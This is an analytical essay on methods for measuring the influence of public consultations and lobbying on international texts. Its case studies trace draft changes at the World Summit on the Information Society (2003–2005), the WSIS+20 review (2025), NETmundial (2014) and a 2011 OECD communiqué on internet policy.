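Drafters often know what will cause trouble and leave it out. Dür gives the example of the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform. In the first worked example, the drafter might have wanted a text at 30 but published one at 40 to head off complaints in the coming consultation. The consultation would then account for 25 points of movement, but comparing the draft with the final text would show only 15. The same comparison would overstate the consultation's influence if the drafter wanted 55 all along and published 40 to have something to concede.

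Betsill and Corell's definition leaves out concessions a drafter makes in anticipation of objections, because nobody has transmitted anything to the drafter. That makes sense for studying what a group did, but a study of what the consultation changed should count these concessions if the drafter was responding to the prospect of comments and would not have made them to a powerful lobby anyway.

Lobbyists sometimes succeed by keeping a text unchanged. If a company persuades a drafter to resist a stricter clause, the draft and the final text may be identical, leaving no reused wording to find. In 18 of the 112 EU policy issues that Bernhagen and colleagues studied, the outcome equalled the reversion point (what would apply if no new policy were adopted), though lobbying may not explain all of these cases. Successes before the first draft are even harder to detect. As Dür notes, a sample drawn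 from the Commission's published proposals leaves out any initiative that lobbyists stopped before the Commission acted.

Participants also limit their requests to what seems winnable. A group that wants 80 may ask for 60, and when the text ends at 55 it appears to have come within 5 points of its goal. Leaving out hopeless requests also inflates success rates. If participants in the second example had dropped 25 such requests before submitting, the drafter would still have adopted 30, but the rate would have been 40% instead of 30%. Any single rate, including a disputed 60% figure for the World Summit on the Information Society, depends on which requests the researcher counts.

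Participants are probably most tempted to trim their proposals where decisions require consensus, because everyone knows roughly what the least willing government will accept. A text limited to what that government accepts could therefore show a very high success rate.

Some requests matter more than others to the people who make them. A group that wins on 20% of issues looks weak, but Dür points out that those may be all the issues it cares about. A company might accept losing eight arguments about a preamble if it wins two exemptions. A researcher could weight each request by its importance to the group, but Bernhagen and colleagues decided against collecting such weights. They doubted that officials could judge how much an issue mattered to somebody else, and they expected most of the groups named in their interviews to have a major stake anyway. That is reasonable for groups prominent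 enough for officials to name, but less so for an open consultation that attracts everybody from multinationals to people with a passing interest.

Experiments avoid several of these problems by varying public input on purpose, but they are rarely possible in a real negotiation.

### What a consultation would have to publish

Better records would remove much of the guesswork. An organiser that wanted others to be able to measure the effect of its consultation would have to publish four things:

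- All drafts, with dates, including the last version that officials had before they asked for comments. With only the published draft and the final text, nobody can tell whether a change came before or after a particular submission.
- All submissions, in searchable form, with the sender's name and the date. This has to include comments from governments and other departments. Without them, a researcher looking at the second example would see 30 successes and have no reason to suspect that 20 had another sponsor.
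- A reasoned response to each point, stating whether the drafter accepted it, which clause changed and why. Identical letters from a mass comment campaign, an organised effort that produces many near-copies, can share one response. Responses like these would have shown which comments Colombia's science ministry used in its AI roadmap.
- A log of private meetings, recording who met whom, when, which provisions they discussed and what papers changed hands. It should cover calls and informal drafting sessions as well.

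The drafter would still write the reasoned responses, and may prefer to credit a public comment with a change that a minister ordered. Researchers could check the responses against dated drafts and the meeting log.

The log also has to start early. Rietig found that academics had the most influence on the climate talks before governments had settled their national positions. Many of the conversations that shape those positions take place in national ministries and are over by the time a UN body circulates a zero draft, the first full text on which it invites comments. A log kept by the UN body alone would miss them.

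## Tracing drafts at the World Summit on the Information Society, 2003 to 2025

The organisers of the World Summit on the Information Society put successive drafts and written submissions online, so a researcher can follow a request from one version to the next. *The Impact of Participation* (Dany, 2006) did this for the Geneva phase, comparing 111 documents from civil society organisations with 15 versions of the two texts that governments adopted in December 2003, a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action.

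Dany started with the drafts of February 2003, when negotiators turned from procedure to content. She listed what civil society groups wanted and why, then checked whether later drafts moved closer to those demands. She used government positions, interviews and participants' reports to judge whether someone else might have caused the changes. She did not count minor gains as real success. She chose internet governance, intellectual property and communication rights because negotiators fought hard over them and civil society had written a great deal about them. That choice probably makes civil society look less successful than it was across the whole text, since governments had the most reason to resist on these issues.

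Dany concluded that civil society's impact on the summit's texts was "marginal", although conditions for influence looked good. Civil society had 3,425 representatives at the summit, almost as many as governments (3,759) and far more than business (525). The formal rules only let them observe public meetings and speak when invited, but from July 2003 delegates increasingly let them into working groups too, partly because diplomats needed help with technical details.

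### What happened to the requests

The main question about internet governance was who should run the address system. The United States and the EU favoured ICANN, while China, Brazil and South Africa wanted the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Most civil society groups wanted to spread responsibility among many bodies and to have a stronger role themselves. In October 2003 they complained that a draft listed five options for coordinating internet policy, none of which mentioned civil society. In the final declaration, governments acknowledged civil society's contribution to running the internet, "especially at community level", and said it should continue. Dany calls this an important success, because a stronger role was the groups' priority. But governments adopted none of the groups' concrete proposals for running the internet. They could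 not agree among themselves, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group.

Civil society was divided over intellectual property. Most groups wanted to loosen copyright and patent rules, authors' and publishers' associations defended them, and indigenous organisations wanted special protection for traditional knowledge. The draft of early November called intellectual property protection "essential" and endorsed the balance struck in existing agreements. Civil society's working group on patents, copyrights and trademarks asked negotiators to delete the paragraph, but they rewrote it. The final version calls both the protection of intellectual property and the sharing of knowledge "important" and no longer endorses the existing agreements, though the new wording didn't change anybody's rights. The publishers did better, but Dany attributes that to the United States and business,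 which wanted the same thing. Only 6% of the people at the summit came from business, so attendance was a poor guide to whose position would prevail.

Support for free and open-source software, which anyone may inspect and modify, also weakened from draft to draft. In March 2003 the draft recommended using open-source software "more broadly", and in September it still encouraged governments to adopt it. In the final texts, governments promise only to raise awareness of different kinds of software, including proprietary software. Open-source campaigners did get the word "applications", which they considered too narrow, replaced with "models".

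Negotiators also softened the indigenous groups' request. *Ambivalenzen der Partizipation*, a 2012 article in which Dany extends her study to the Tunis phase, quotes an early version of the action plan that would have required people to "obtain authorization from indigenous peoples" before displaying their traditional knowledge. Three weeks later, negotiators replaced this requirement with a promise to cooperate with indigenous peoples so that they could benefit more from their knowledge. That promise stayed in the final plan.

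Many groups wanted governments to recognise a "right to communicate". Some meant a new human right, others used the phrase as a label for existing rights such as freedom of expression, and a few press and publishing associations opposed the idea. In July 2003 Brazil proposed recognising it as a fundamental human right. The proposal went into the draft in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed, but the next version omitted it. Governments did keep a sentence calling communication "a fundamental social process, a basic human need" and the foundation of all social organisation. According to Dany's later article, this sentence came word for word from a civil society campaign, which had offered it as a reason for recognising the right.

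### How open access disappeared and came back

Open access means making research free to read online. A civil society working group on scientific information wanted governments to promote it. Australia and Fiji supported the idea, and it entered the draft declaration in July 2003. The August draft of the action plan contained two passages that Dany traced directly to the group's submission. One promoted sharing scientific papers over peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchange files with one another. The other would have set up a programme, funded by the UN or its agencies, to create a worldwide portal to open-access journals and an archive of scientific papers.

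The passage on open access disappeared from the declaration in September. Francis Muguet, who chaired the working group, heard from several people that this was an accident. They said someone had circled the passage in red during internal discussions, and a diplomat took the circle as an instruction to ask for its deletion in the plenary session. Dany repeats this second-hand story in a footnote, but an accident would not fully explain why the November draft still used "universal" and "equitable" access instead of open access. The working group objected that "equitable access" was a commercial term that did not fit information people had created to give away.

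Shortly before the summit, governments put open access back. The final declaration supports "open access initiatives for scientific publishing", and the peer-to-peer passage returned almost unchanged. But governments did not restore the programme for a portal, which was the commitment that would have cost the UN money. The final plan merely encourages initiatives to improve access to open-access journals and archives. A researcher who compared only the July and September drafts would see a political defeat, while one who only searched the final text for "open access" would see a victory and miss the loss of the portal programme.

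### When requests entered and when they left

Requests on intellectual property and communication rights mostly entered the drafts between February and August 2003. Many dropped out from September onwards, as governments fixed their positions and looked for wording they could all accept. Dany infers that governments were more responsive early on, when they had not yet decided what they wanted. That fits the idea that drafters use consultations to learn. But entering an early draft is weaker evidence of influence than surviving the last few weeks of drafting, because the mid-2003 drafts were full of competing proposals, many of them in brackets, and governments could add another without committing to it.

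Civil society may have contributed to the late losses. Its representatives withdrew from the drafting in frustration in November 2003 and published their own declaration two days before the summit opened. But many of their requests had already disappeared from the draft.

On internet governance the timing was reversed, and civil society made its gains towards the end, while the governments were deadlocked. These gains were mostly recognition, the kind of late concession one would expect from organisers who want approval for the result.

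For her 2012 article, Dany analysed 50 official documents and 150 from NGOs, and added the financing of internet access as a fourth issue. She found the same decline towards the end of the Tunis phase in 2005. She also found that the groups with influence were mostly large Western organisations with experience of the UN. Renate Bloem, president of an umbrella body for NGOs accredited to the UN, criticised a report on financing for relying too heavily on private investment, and a day later negotiators amended the corresponding passage in their draft. Smaller groups, many of them French-speaking, asked unsuccessfully for a tax on international communications.

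The requests were not equally hard to grant, so this is weaker evidence of capture within civil society than it seems. Governments can qualify a sentence about private investment much more easily than they can agree on a tax, whoever asks. Dany's evidence about how access worked is stronger. Because much of that access was informal, delegates could consult people they already knew and shut everyone out again when serious bargaining began.

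### Marginal influence or 60 percent of the text

One Country's *Civil Society innovates for influence at WSIS* gives a much more flattering figure, reporting that some 60% of the "language and/or ideas" in the final Geneva documents came from civil society. One Country is the newsletter of the Bahá'í International Community, itself an NGO. The article attributes the figure to "one count" but doesn't identify who did the counting or describe the method.

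The figure could be roughly right even if Dany is right, because the two measure different things. Suppose 60 of the final text's 100 statements resemble something in civil society's submissions, and civil society made 300 requests, ten of which it considered essential. If the 60 statements correspond to 60 lesser requests, civil society can say that it supplied 60% of the text, although it won only 20% of its requests and none of the essential ones. Some of the 60 statements may also have come from governments or older UN resolutions.

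The sentence about communication would count towards the 60%, since civil society wrote it. Dany counts it as a consolation prize, because civil society had wanted the right that the sentence was meant to justify. "Language and/or ideas" is also a broad category. Almost everybody at the summit favoured wider internet access, so any statement in favour of it would match somebody's submission.

Dany's method could miss influence that civil society had before the first draft Dany examined. Bloem told *One Country* that civil society had shifted the summit's focus from technology to human beings. If this happened before February 2003, the first draft would already reflect it. The claim is plausible, but without earlier drafts it is hard to separate civil society's influence from what development agencies and poorer countries wanted anyway.

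*Whose Summit?* (Souter, 2007) reached a conclusion similar to Dany's using different methods. Souter and a colleague observed the whole four-year process, interviewed forty key participants in detail and studied five developing countries. They found that civil society made "limited" policy gains, had relatively little impact on the texts about development, and gained mainly knowledge and contacts. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society organisations, commissioned the study and had no obvious interest in playing down civil society's success.

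### The working group and the Internet Governance Forum

People who think civil society influenced the summit often point to the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) and the forum it proposed, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). In Geneva, governments had asked for the group, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan set it up in November 2004. Nongovernmental members took part on equal terms with officials. The chair, Nitin Desai, asked everyone to speak as an individual, and members agreed not to reveal who had said what. According to Dany, the civil society members got their positions into the group's report, which strongly influenced the negotiations before Tunis. Governments created the IGF at Tunis in 2005.

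That is better evidence of influence than anything from the Geneva drafts, because people outside government helped to write the proposal. But Dany concludes that governments set up the working group mainly because the United States and China, each with its supporters, were deadlocked over who should run the internet. Civil society had asked to take part in internet governance, and the deadlock gave governments a reason to agree.

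The deadlock also helps to explain why the IGF had, as Souter put it, "substantial scope but insignificant powers". The United States could accept a discussion forum because it left ICANN in place, and ICANN's critics gained somewhere at the UN to keep raising the subject. One would expect such a forum if both sides had a veto. Governments might well have agreed to keep talking even without civil society, but they would probably not have designed a UN forum in which companies, engineers and campaigners take part as freely as ministers do. The best case for civil society's influence therefore concerns who may attend and speak, since the dispute over control of the internet remained unresolved.

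Even this success benefited some groups more than others. The civil society caucus on internet governance nominated five of the working group's eight civil society members, through a hurried selection process that other groups criticised as opaque. Dany found that these members concentrated on securing a role for civil society in future institutions. Other civil society requests, such as addresses in more languages and a more critical look at ICANN, got less attention. This does not show that the members acted in bad faith, but they did gain more forums to take part in.

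The Task Force on Financial Mechanisms, which also met between the two summits, worked in the usual UN way, with a limited number of representatives reviewing consultants' reports. Souter found that its conclusions quickly led to agreement, while the WGIG's report did not secure the same consensus. Finance may have been easier to settle, since the World Bank and the EU were moving to support African infrastructure at the time. Souter thinks the WGIG's open method could work elsewhere, but only in limited contexts. It suited a complicated subject that many of the disputants did not understand and that governments did not already control.

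### The 2025 review

Twenty years later, the UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results in a process known as WSIS+20. The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya led the drafting as co-facilitators. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, by the internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter, describes how the text developed. The co-facilitators published an outline, the "elements paper," in June 2025 and held two rounds of consultations. At the end of August they released a zero draft, which drew more than 100 written comments from all kinds of stakeholders. They published two revisions, Rev.1 on 7 November and Rev.2 on 3 December.

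In its *Input to the Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS welcomed the zero draft as an advance on the elements paper. Carvell notes in *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 Outcomes Document* (2025) that the UN also published a copy of Rev.2 with the changes marked. This makes the changes easy to find, but governments were commenting on the same drafts, so readers cannot tell from this copy alone whose comments led to them.

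On 9 December, governments began the final negotiations behind closed doors. Even the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, which the co-facilitators supported as a link between governments and everyone else, could not send a silent observer. Most governments seemed fairly satisfied with Rev.2 at first, but once they went through it line by line, they put most of its 127 paragraphs in brackets within three days.

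The co-facilitators then circulated Rev.3 under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. A handful of governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. Rev.4 failed too. The president of the General Assembly then drafted a compromise overnight, and governments adopted it by consensus on 17 December. Afnic, which runs France's .fr addresses, gives a similar account.

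### What changed between the drafts

Comparing the United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025) with the version that the UN General Assembly adopted shows how several provisions fared.

| Subject | Zero draft, August 2025 | Adopted text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in decisions (paragraph 5) | Encourages full participation by developing countries in decision-making | Mentions barriers to participation but has no such call |
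| Environmental reporting | Calls for global reporting standards | Has no such call in the section on the environment |
| Surveillance | Asks states to restrict "targeted" surveillance technologies to lawful, necessary and proportionate uses | Applies these limits to surveillance technologies in general, and asks companies to respect human rights |
| UN human rights office | "Acknowledges" its digital advisory service, which depends on requests and voluntary funding | "Notes" its expert advice, without mentioning the service or those limits |
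| Financing | Proposes no task force | Invites the ITU to set up an internal task force, within existing resources |
| IGF | Makes it permanent | Makes it permanent |

The changes to the call on participation are the easiest to place in time. In the zero draft, the call covered only developing countries. CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, reports in *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* that by Rev.2 it covered "full and active participation by all stakeholders" in decision-making, governance and the setting of standards. So the call became broader while the consultations were open, then disappeared from paragraph 5 of the adopted text after governments closed the talks, much as requests had been added and removed in 2003. This sequence does not prove that comments broadened the call, since a government may also have asked for the change.

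It is harder to tell when the call for environmental reporting standards was removed. CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025) lists environmental protection among the subjects that had already changed by November, so the call may have been removed before the closed talks. Governments also dropped a reference to human rights abuses in mining and a call to comply with the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, but kept a request for international standards for designing sustainable digital products.

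The commitments on surveillance, by contrast, are wider on paper than they were in August. Governments changed "deep concern" to "concern", but they extended the limits beyond targeted surveillance and added a request to companies. Kleinwächter also considers the passage on the human rights office a step forward. That may be true compared with earlier UN texts, but the passage is a mixed result when set against the zero draft, because governments removed both the named service and the conditions attached to it.

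Some provisions disappeared from the drafts and later returned. CADE reports that Rev.2 restored language from the zero draft on countering online violence and hate speech. The adopted version keeps a paragraph on this, but that paragraph omits the zero draft's references to gender-based violence and disinformation. Another paragraph, from which Saudi Arabia and Nigeria distanced themselves, still mentions sexual and gender-based violence.

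We can learn little about the effect of the consultation from the permanent IGF, the success that supporters of multistakeholder governance mention most readily. CADE's *Zero Draft of WSIS+20 outcome document made available* (2025) shows that it was already in the first full text, and Kleinwächter writes that nobody challenged it in the final negotiations. Non-government participants wanted it, and apparently every government either wanted it too or didn't care enough to object. Non-government participants may have helped to persuade governments before August, but we can't tell from the later drafts.

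Some governments wanted the IGF to have a separate track in which governments would negotiate recommendations, while the IGF's supporters thought this would destroy the forum's character. In the compromise, governments invited the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Civil society and engineers had good reason to welcome those words, but some governments were also on their side.

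### Who weakened the text

Kleinwächter calls the adopted document the lowest level on which adversaries could agree, and some of the late edits clearly weakened the text. In Rev.2 (United Nations, 2025), governments were "reaffirming" the Pact for the Future, a broad 2024 agreement, and its digital annex. In the adopted version, they only welcome the convening of the summit that produced the Pact. In Rev.3 (United Nations, 2025), governments were "welcoming" a recent conference on development finance and its outcome. In Rev.4 (United Nations, 2025), produced two days later, they were only "recalling" them.

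These edits came after companies, campaigners and engineers had left the room, so the need for every government's consent explains them better than breadth of participation does, as the veto model would suggest. The same need shaped the one new body on financing. Developing countries insisted on a task force, while the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom opposed an independent institution. The governments settled on a group inside the ITU with no new money, due to report in 2027. It was still a larger addition than any in the table's other rows, and governments had demanded it.

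The veto had limits, though. The United States rejected all references to gender, climate and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but it recorded its objections and let the document pass with all three included. Many other governments also accepted paragraphs they disliked, and several complained that the whole document was too weak. A government risks little by accepting a text with reservations when the text is not legally binding, so consensus on soft law can produce something more ambitious than the least willing government would have written.

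A group of leading US technology organisations may have helped to prevent a collapse. After Rev.3, when the United States indicated that it would probably call for a vote, they wrote to the State Department urging it to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The United States did not ask for a vote, but this sequence alone does not establish whether the letter influenced that decision. If it did, the organisations succeeded by lobbying a government that could block consensus rather than by commenting on a draft, and few campaign groups could lobby as effectively.

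### Counting the word "multistakeholder"

Kleinwächter also measures progress by counting the words "multistakeholder" and "stakeholders". Together they appear 22 times in the Tunis Agenda of 2005, 19 times in the ten-year review of 2015 and 51 times in the 2025 text, and he concludes that the 2025 review strengthened the multistakeholder approach. Differences in document length explain little of the increase, since the rate rose from about 18 uses per 100 paragraphs in 2005 to 27 in 2015 and 40 in 2025.

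The bigger problem is that the count treats every use alike. Governments use "stakeholders" both when they invite people to help make decisions and when they ask them to do work, such as calling on "all stakeholders" to improve data on electronic waste. A text could add many such requests without giving anyone outside government more say. Kleinwächter himself complains that many governments pay only lip service to the multistakeholder model, and the governments that adopted the 51 references had kept everyone else out of the final talks.

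Combining the two words also hides how much more common "stakeholders" is. It appears more than twenty times in the first 75 paragraphs of the 2025 text, while "multi-stakeholder" appears only twice. One of those two uses is in a passage repeating a call the General Assembly made in 2015.

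## Comparing drafts at NETmundial, UNESCO and the OECD

At WSIS, governments wrote the text, and many requests from other groups appeared in early drafts but disappeared later. Such requests might last longer if people outside government help write the text. A committee of officials, companies, campaigners, academics and engineers drafted the NETmundial statement on internet governance in 2014. Invited experts prepared the first drafts of the OECD's 2019 principles on AI and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI.

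NETmundial was a two-day meeting in São Paulo in April 2014. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, announced it after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency had spied on her phone. *Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016) reports 1,229 participants from 97 countries. Governments sent 38.5% of them, more than twice the share from civil society, the next largest group. The organisers wanted a non-binding statement containing a set of principles and a roadmap for improving internet institutions.

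### Who wrote the NETmundial statement

The organisers received 188 submissions by early March, and an executive committee with members from every stakeholder group turned them into a draft. According to Brown and colleagues, the committee favoured subjects that many submissions mentioned. It kept a paragraph only if its own members agreed on it and could reasonably expect the full meeting to agree too. The committee never published these rules, under which a request could fail because the drafters expected an objection that nobody had yet made.

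NETmundial's *Information regarding the Draft Outcome Document* (2014) records that the executive committee sent its draft to a high-level committee on 3 April and gave members until 9 April to comment. The high-level committee's 27 members consisted of a Brazilian minister, who chaired it, 12 other government representatives, two from international organisations and 12 from outside government. Some members sent comments individually, but they never discussed the draft together, so the executive committee could not easily tell how much support a suggestion had.

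The public draft came out on 14 April, and for the next week anybody could comment on individual paragraphs online. NETmundial (2014) received 1,370 comments, including 584 from people who described themselves as civil society and 342 from the private sector, though nobody checked these descriptions. The secretariat compiled a report on the comments in 14 hours, and the executive committee had one day to read it before the meeting opened.

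In São Paulo, speakers from governments, business, civil society and the technical and academic communities queued at separate microphones and had two minutes each to speak. People at 33 remote hubs around the world could join in. After each day's session, small drafting groups revised the text on a screen as observers watched. The observers were supposed to stay silent, but the drafters sometimes asked them for advice. Remote participants had no access to the drafting. On the last day, the high-level committee reviewed the text and changed it again shortly before the closing ceremony.

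### Four disputes across three drafts

There are three versions of the NETmundial principles. WikiLeaks published the executive committee's draft from early April. NETmundial (2014) released a draft for comment, then adopted its statement on 24 April. An anonymous user of Diffchecker, a website for comparing texts, set the two drafts side by side.

| Subject | Committee draft, early April | Public draft, 14 April | Adopted text, 24 April |
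|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | The internet should stay neutral and free from discrimination | No such principle, but "equal technical treatment" of all data | Neither phrase, but net neutrality is on a list of points for later discussion |
| Surveillance | No arbitrary or unlawful surveillance | The same protection | The same protection, and a review of surveillance laws and practices |
| Intermediary liability | Limited in line with international best practice | Not mentioned | Limits should promote growth and creativity, and everyone should cooperate against illegal activity |
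| Access to knowledge | Access to information listed as a right | A right to access, share, create and distribute information | The same right, "consistent with the rights of authors and creators" |

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Best Bits, a civil society coalition whose response Public Knowledge republished, welcomed the mention of neutrality in the committee draft and asked for the term "net neutrality" to be used. The drafters instead removed the line before the public consultation began. A letter that Glorioso (2014) circulated in *My thoughts on NETmundial and the Future of Internet Governance* may help to explain why. In it, Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the European Commission, told her colleagues on the high-level committee that she was "not convinced" the document should cover either net neutrality or the liability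 of intermediaries. Five days later, the draft no longer included the lines on either subject.

Kroes was probably not the only one. Niels ten Oever of Article 19, a free-expression group, told Elektor's *Inside NETmundial* (2014) that a second leak had shown the committee members' comments and the positions of "certain governments, especially India and the US". He blamed the high-level committee for removing net neutrality and weakening the reference to human rights. Kroes, however, had asked for stronger language on human rights, and the phrase she had criticized as too weak, "sensitive to human rights", also disappeared.

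At NETmundial in São Paulo, Brazil's government wanted the statement to include net neutrality, which the country had just put into national law. But *World internet cup in Brazil* (Ermert, 2014) describes a long queue of company representatives, from Microsoft to AT&T, who recommended leaving it out because countries disagreed too much about it. The drafters added the term, but only to the list of topics for further discussion. They also cut the draft's nearest equivalent to a net neutrality rule, "equal technical treatment of all protocols and data", which ten Oever had regarded as a technical description of the same principle.

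This weakening differed from the late edits at WSIS+20, when only governments were still taking part. NETmundial's organisers wanted agreement among all the stakeholder groups, which gave companies something closer to a veto than a normal comment period would, though they had no formal one. It is impossible to say how much their objections added to those of governments, since the US regulator was itself proposing to let content companies pay for priority.

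### Why the surveillance text is hard to judge

Mass surveillance was the reason for holding the meeting, and according to the table, the text on it improved. Under the roadmap in the public draft, surveillance, "including mass surveillance", was to follow states' obligations under human rights law. Ermert quotes almost the same sentence from the US government. Campaigners disliked the implication that mass surveillance could be lawful. Ten Oever's coalition wanted the meeting to call mass surveillance a violation of fundamental human rights and to endorse the "necessary and proportionate" principles, a set of limits on surveillance that NGOs had written. The Just Net Coalition (2014) also asked for a reference to the principles.

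Neither request succeeded. The adopted principles instead call for states' surveillance laws and practices to be reviewed "with a view to upholding the right to privacy". That passage repeats almost word for word a resolution on digital privacy that the UN General Assembly had adopted four months earlier. Governments had already agreed to this language without NETmundial, so they could hardly object to it.

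Comparing the published drafts also misses the version that the drafting groups produced after the public draft and before the final statement. Brown and colleagues report that on the last day the high-level committee deleted some of that version's text on mass surveillance at the request of the United States. Internet Policy Review also published a complaint that a small group of powerful actors overrode widely supported wording on surveillance, net neutrality and access to knowledge in the final hours. So the comments and open sessions may have produced a stronger text than either published version, though the committee changed it within a day.

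### How rights holders changed the text

Internet intermediaries are companies, such as access providers, search engines and social networks, that carry or host what other people publish. Limits on their liability protect them from being sued for what their users do. The subject was missing from the public draft but came back at the meeting. Ermert (2014), in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than “Rough Consensus”*, quotes a proposal that called it "essential" to protect intermediaries from liability for their users' actions, within the limits of the law, so that people could exercise their rights in practice.

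The paragraph in the final statement has the heading "Protection of intermediaries" but gives them less protection. It calls for liability limits that promote "economic growth, innovation, creativity and free flow of information", and encourages all stakeholders to cooperate to "address and deter illegal activity, consistent with fair process". *NETmundial, multistakeholderism and fair process* (2014), by EDRi, a network of European civil rights groups, criticised the paragraph as an invitation to companies to police their customers. It pointed out that "fair process", unlike due process or a fair trial, is not a concept in international law. Yet anyone comparing the public draft with the final statement would count the new paragraph as a gain for internet companies and their users.

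Participants disagree about who was responsible for the change. Brown and colleagues attribute it to France. Technology Liberation Front's *NETmundial wrap-up* (2014), a participant's account, attributes it to the United States, which did not want to endorse protection for intermediaries without also mentioning their role in policing themselves. Both governments may have asked for it. Ermert adds that 21st Century Fox and the Motion Picture Association supported stronger intellectual property protection in the principles.

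The addition about authors and creators is easier to trace. In the online consultation, twelve commenters, ten from the private sector and two from universities, complained that the draft left out creators' rights. Several cited Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects authors' interests in their work. According to NETmundial's *Working Session 3* (2014), speakers in São Paulo raised the same concern, and one of the people running the session thought it might be "worthwhile considering". The final text made the right to share information subject to authors' and creators' rights "as established in law".

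Private-sector commenters were also especially active on the paragraph about "permissionless innovation", the freedom to launch new services without asking permission. Some commenters feared it would encourage copyright violations. The drafters kept the phrase but added "consistent with other principles in this document", and those principles by then included the rights of creators.

Critics describe the result, with some justification, as a victory for Hollywood. The rights holders had also made their case in the open consultation, under the same rules as everyone else. If their comments caused the change, the consultation affected the outcome by weakening a right that most civil society groups wanted unqualified. A few organised companies sought a narrow qualification and got it, much as Olson and Stigler would have predicted. This is harder to call capture, because creators' rights are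 human rights too, and France might have insisted on them even if no company had commented.

### What happened in the last hours

The civil society request that can be traced most clearly concerns the IANA functions, which include maintaining the central registers that keep internet names and addresses unique. ICANN performed these functions under a contract with the US government, which had just announced that it would give up its role. Some campaigners did not want the organisation that makes domain name policy to carry it out too. Ten Oever's coalition proposed a sentence calling it desirable to "keep an adequate separation" between making policy and running the registers.

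The public draft had no such sentence, but the final statement says it is "desirable to discuss the adequate relation between the policy and operational aspects". The shared wording makes it very likely that the sentence came from the coalition. Brown and colleagues report that ICANN had it diluted in the last meeting of the high-level committee. ICANN had an obvious interest in the change, had a representative on the committee and helped fund the event. Changing "keep" to "discuss" and "separation" to "relation" removed the request but left most of the sentence in place, so a search for reused text would still count it as a success for civil society.

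Brazil, the host, brought back a reference to the "respective roles and responsibilities" of stakeholders at the same meeting. Governments often cite that phrase from the Tunis Agenda to claim a special role for themselves. According to the Technology Liberation Front's account, participants had agreed to remove it. The final statement says that roles should be interpreted "in a flexible manner", and the writer, who was in the room when the committee approved the text, did not hear anyone announce the addition. The writer also says that nobody consulted the room about extending the surveillance passage to "non-state actors". This criticism is more convincing because it comes from an opponent of net neutrality rules who was fairly content with the document as a whole.

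Russia, India, Cuba and a group of civil society organisations recorded objections after participants in the closing session had applauded the text. In a statement published by APC, the organisations said they were disappointed with the text on net neutrality and surveillance, and with the lack of safeguards in its passage on intermediaries. Russia complained that the high-level committee had finished the document without explaining which proposals it accepted, and that Russia's idea of a UN mechanism for internet policy had been ignored. India felt that the text did not fully reflect its positions.

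So the late changes favoured only some governments. India had a seat on the high-level committee and still lost. The United States, France and Brazil got specific changes there, mostly qualifications and deletions that nobody had time to reopen. Russia wanted a new institution, which would have needed far more agreement.

Robin Gross of IP Justice, a civil liberties group, was more positive in CircleID's *A Civil Society Perspective on NETmundial Final Outcome* (2014). Gross thought that civil society had won broad principles, such as democracy, openness and managing the internet in the public interest, but had lost the specific wording on the most disputed issues. Gross suggested that civil society may have gained the principles in exchange for giving up the wording. That is possible, but there is no sign that anyone offered such a bargain, and governments may simply have found the principles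 easy to accept.

### Smaller requests that got through

Many comments asked for changes to single words, and some succeeded. In the public draft, people could express themselves online "without arbitrary interference". A commenter from the technical community wanted to delete "arbitrary", arguing that without a definition it could excuse almost any censorship. Ten others, from universities, civil society, government and business, agreed. In the final text, the drafters replaced the sentence with Article 19 of the Universal Declaration, which has no such qualification. They also dropped "may" from the claim that the principles "may contribute" to better governance, as four commenters had asked.

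Other easy requests failed. Commenters said it was misleading to claim contributions from "all stakeholders around the globe", but the claim stayed in. The sentence containing "may" also kept a grammatical mistake that somebody had pointed out. The drafters had one day to read more than a thousand comments, so they probably missed some they would have gladly accepted.

On accountability, the executive committee's leaked draft called for mechanisms of "redress", meaning a remedy for people whom a decision harms. The public draft included only "review". The final text has both, and requires "independent" checks. The consultation and the meeting restored redress after the first private review had dropped it, and the last private review kept it.

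Governments had already accepted the wording of Article 19, Article 27 and the UN privacy resolution. According to Brown and colleagues, each drafting group included a representative of the Brazilian government, a trained diplomat who could advise on such "agreed language". This seems to have helped both civil society and rights holders. Campaigners could replace a weak sentence on free expression with an old UN one, but no government backed the "necessary and proportionate" principles. A request that quotes an earlier agreement is easier to accept but less likely to commit anybody to something new.

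The reuse of diplomatic language complicates attempts to measure influence by computer. Brown and colleagues compared the vocabulary and topics of 181 submissions with those of the final statement. Government submissions were the most similar on average, so the researchers called them the most influential. But governments and the drafters both wrote in the style of UN documents, which may explain the similarity. The single closest submission came from a civil society group, the Center for Democracy & Technology, though nobody has described that group as the most influential participant. Survey respondents also thought the statement represented governments' interests best and civil society's worst. One of the researchers had sat on the executive committee, which gave the team inside knowledge but also a stake in how the process looked.

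### The OECD text behind the intermediaries paragraph

The wording on intermediaries was also reused. According to the Technology Liberation Front, it came from a June 2011 OECD communiqué on internet policy-making, and the United States had already accepted it. The communiqué linked limits on liability to growth, creativity and the free flow of information, and also to the part intermediaries could play in deterring illegal activity.

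The OECD has standing advisory bodies for business, trade unions, the technical community and civil society. In 2011, the civil society body declined to endorse the communiqué, objecting that it put too much weight on enforcing intellectual property and could turn internet companies into private police. Business and the technical community supported the text, and governments went ahead with it, so consultation let civil society refuse its approval publicly but didn't let it stop the communiqué.

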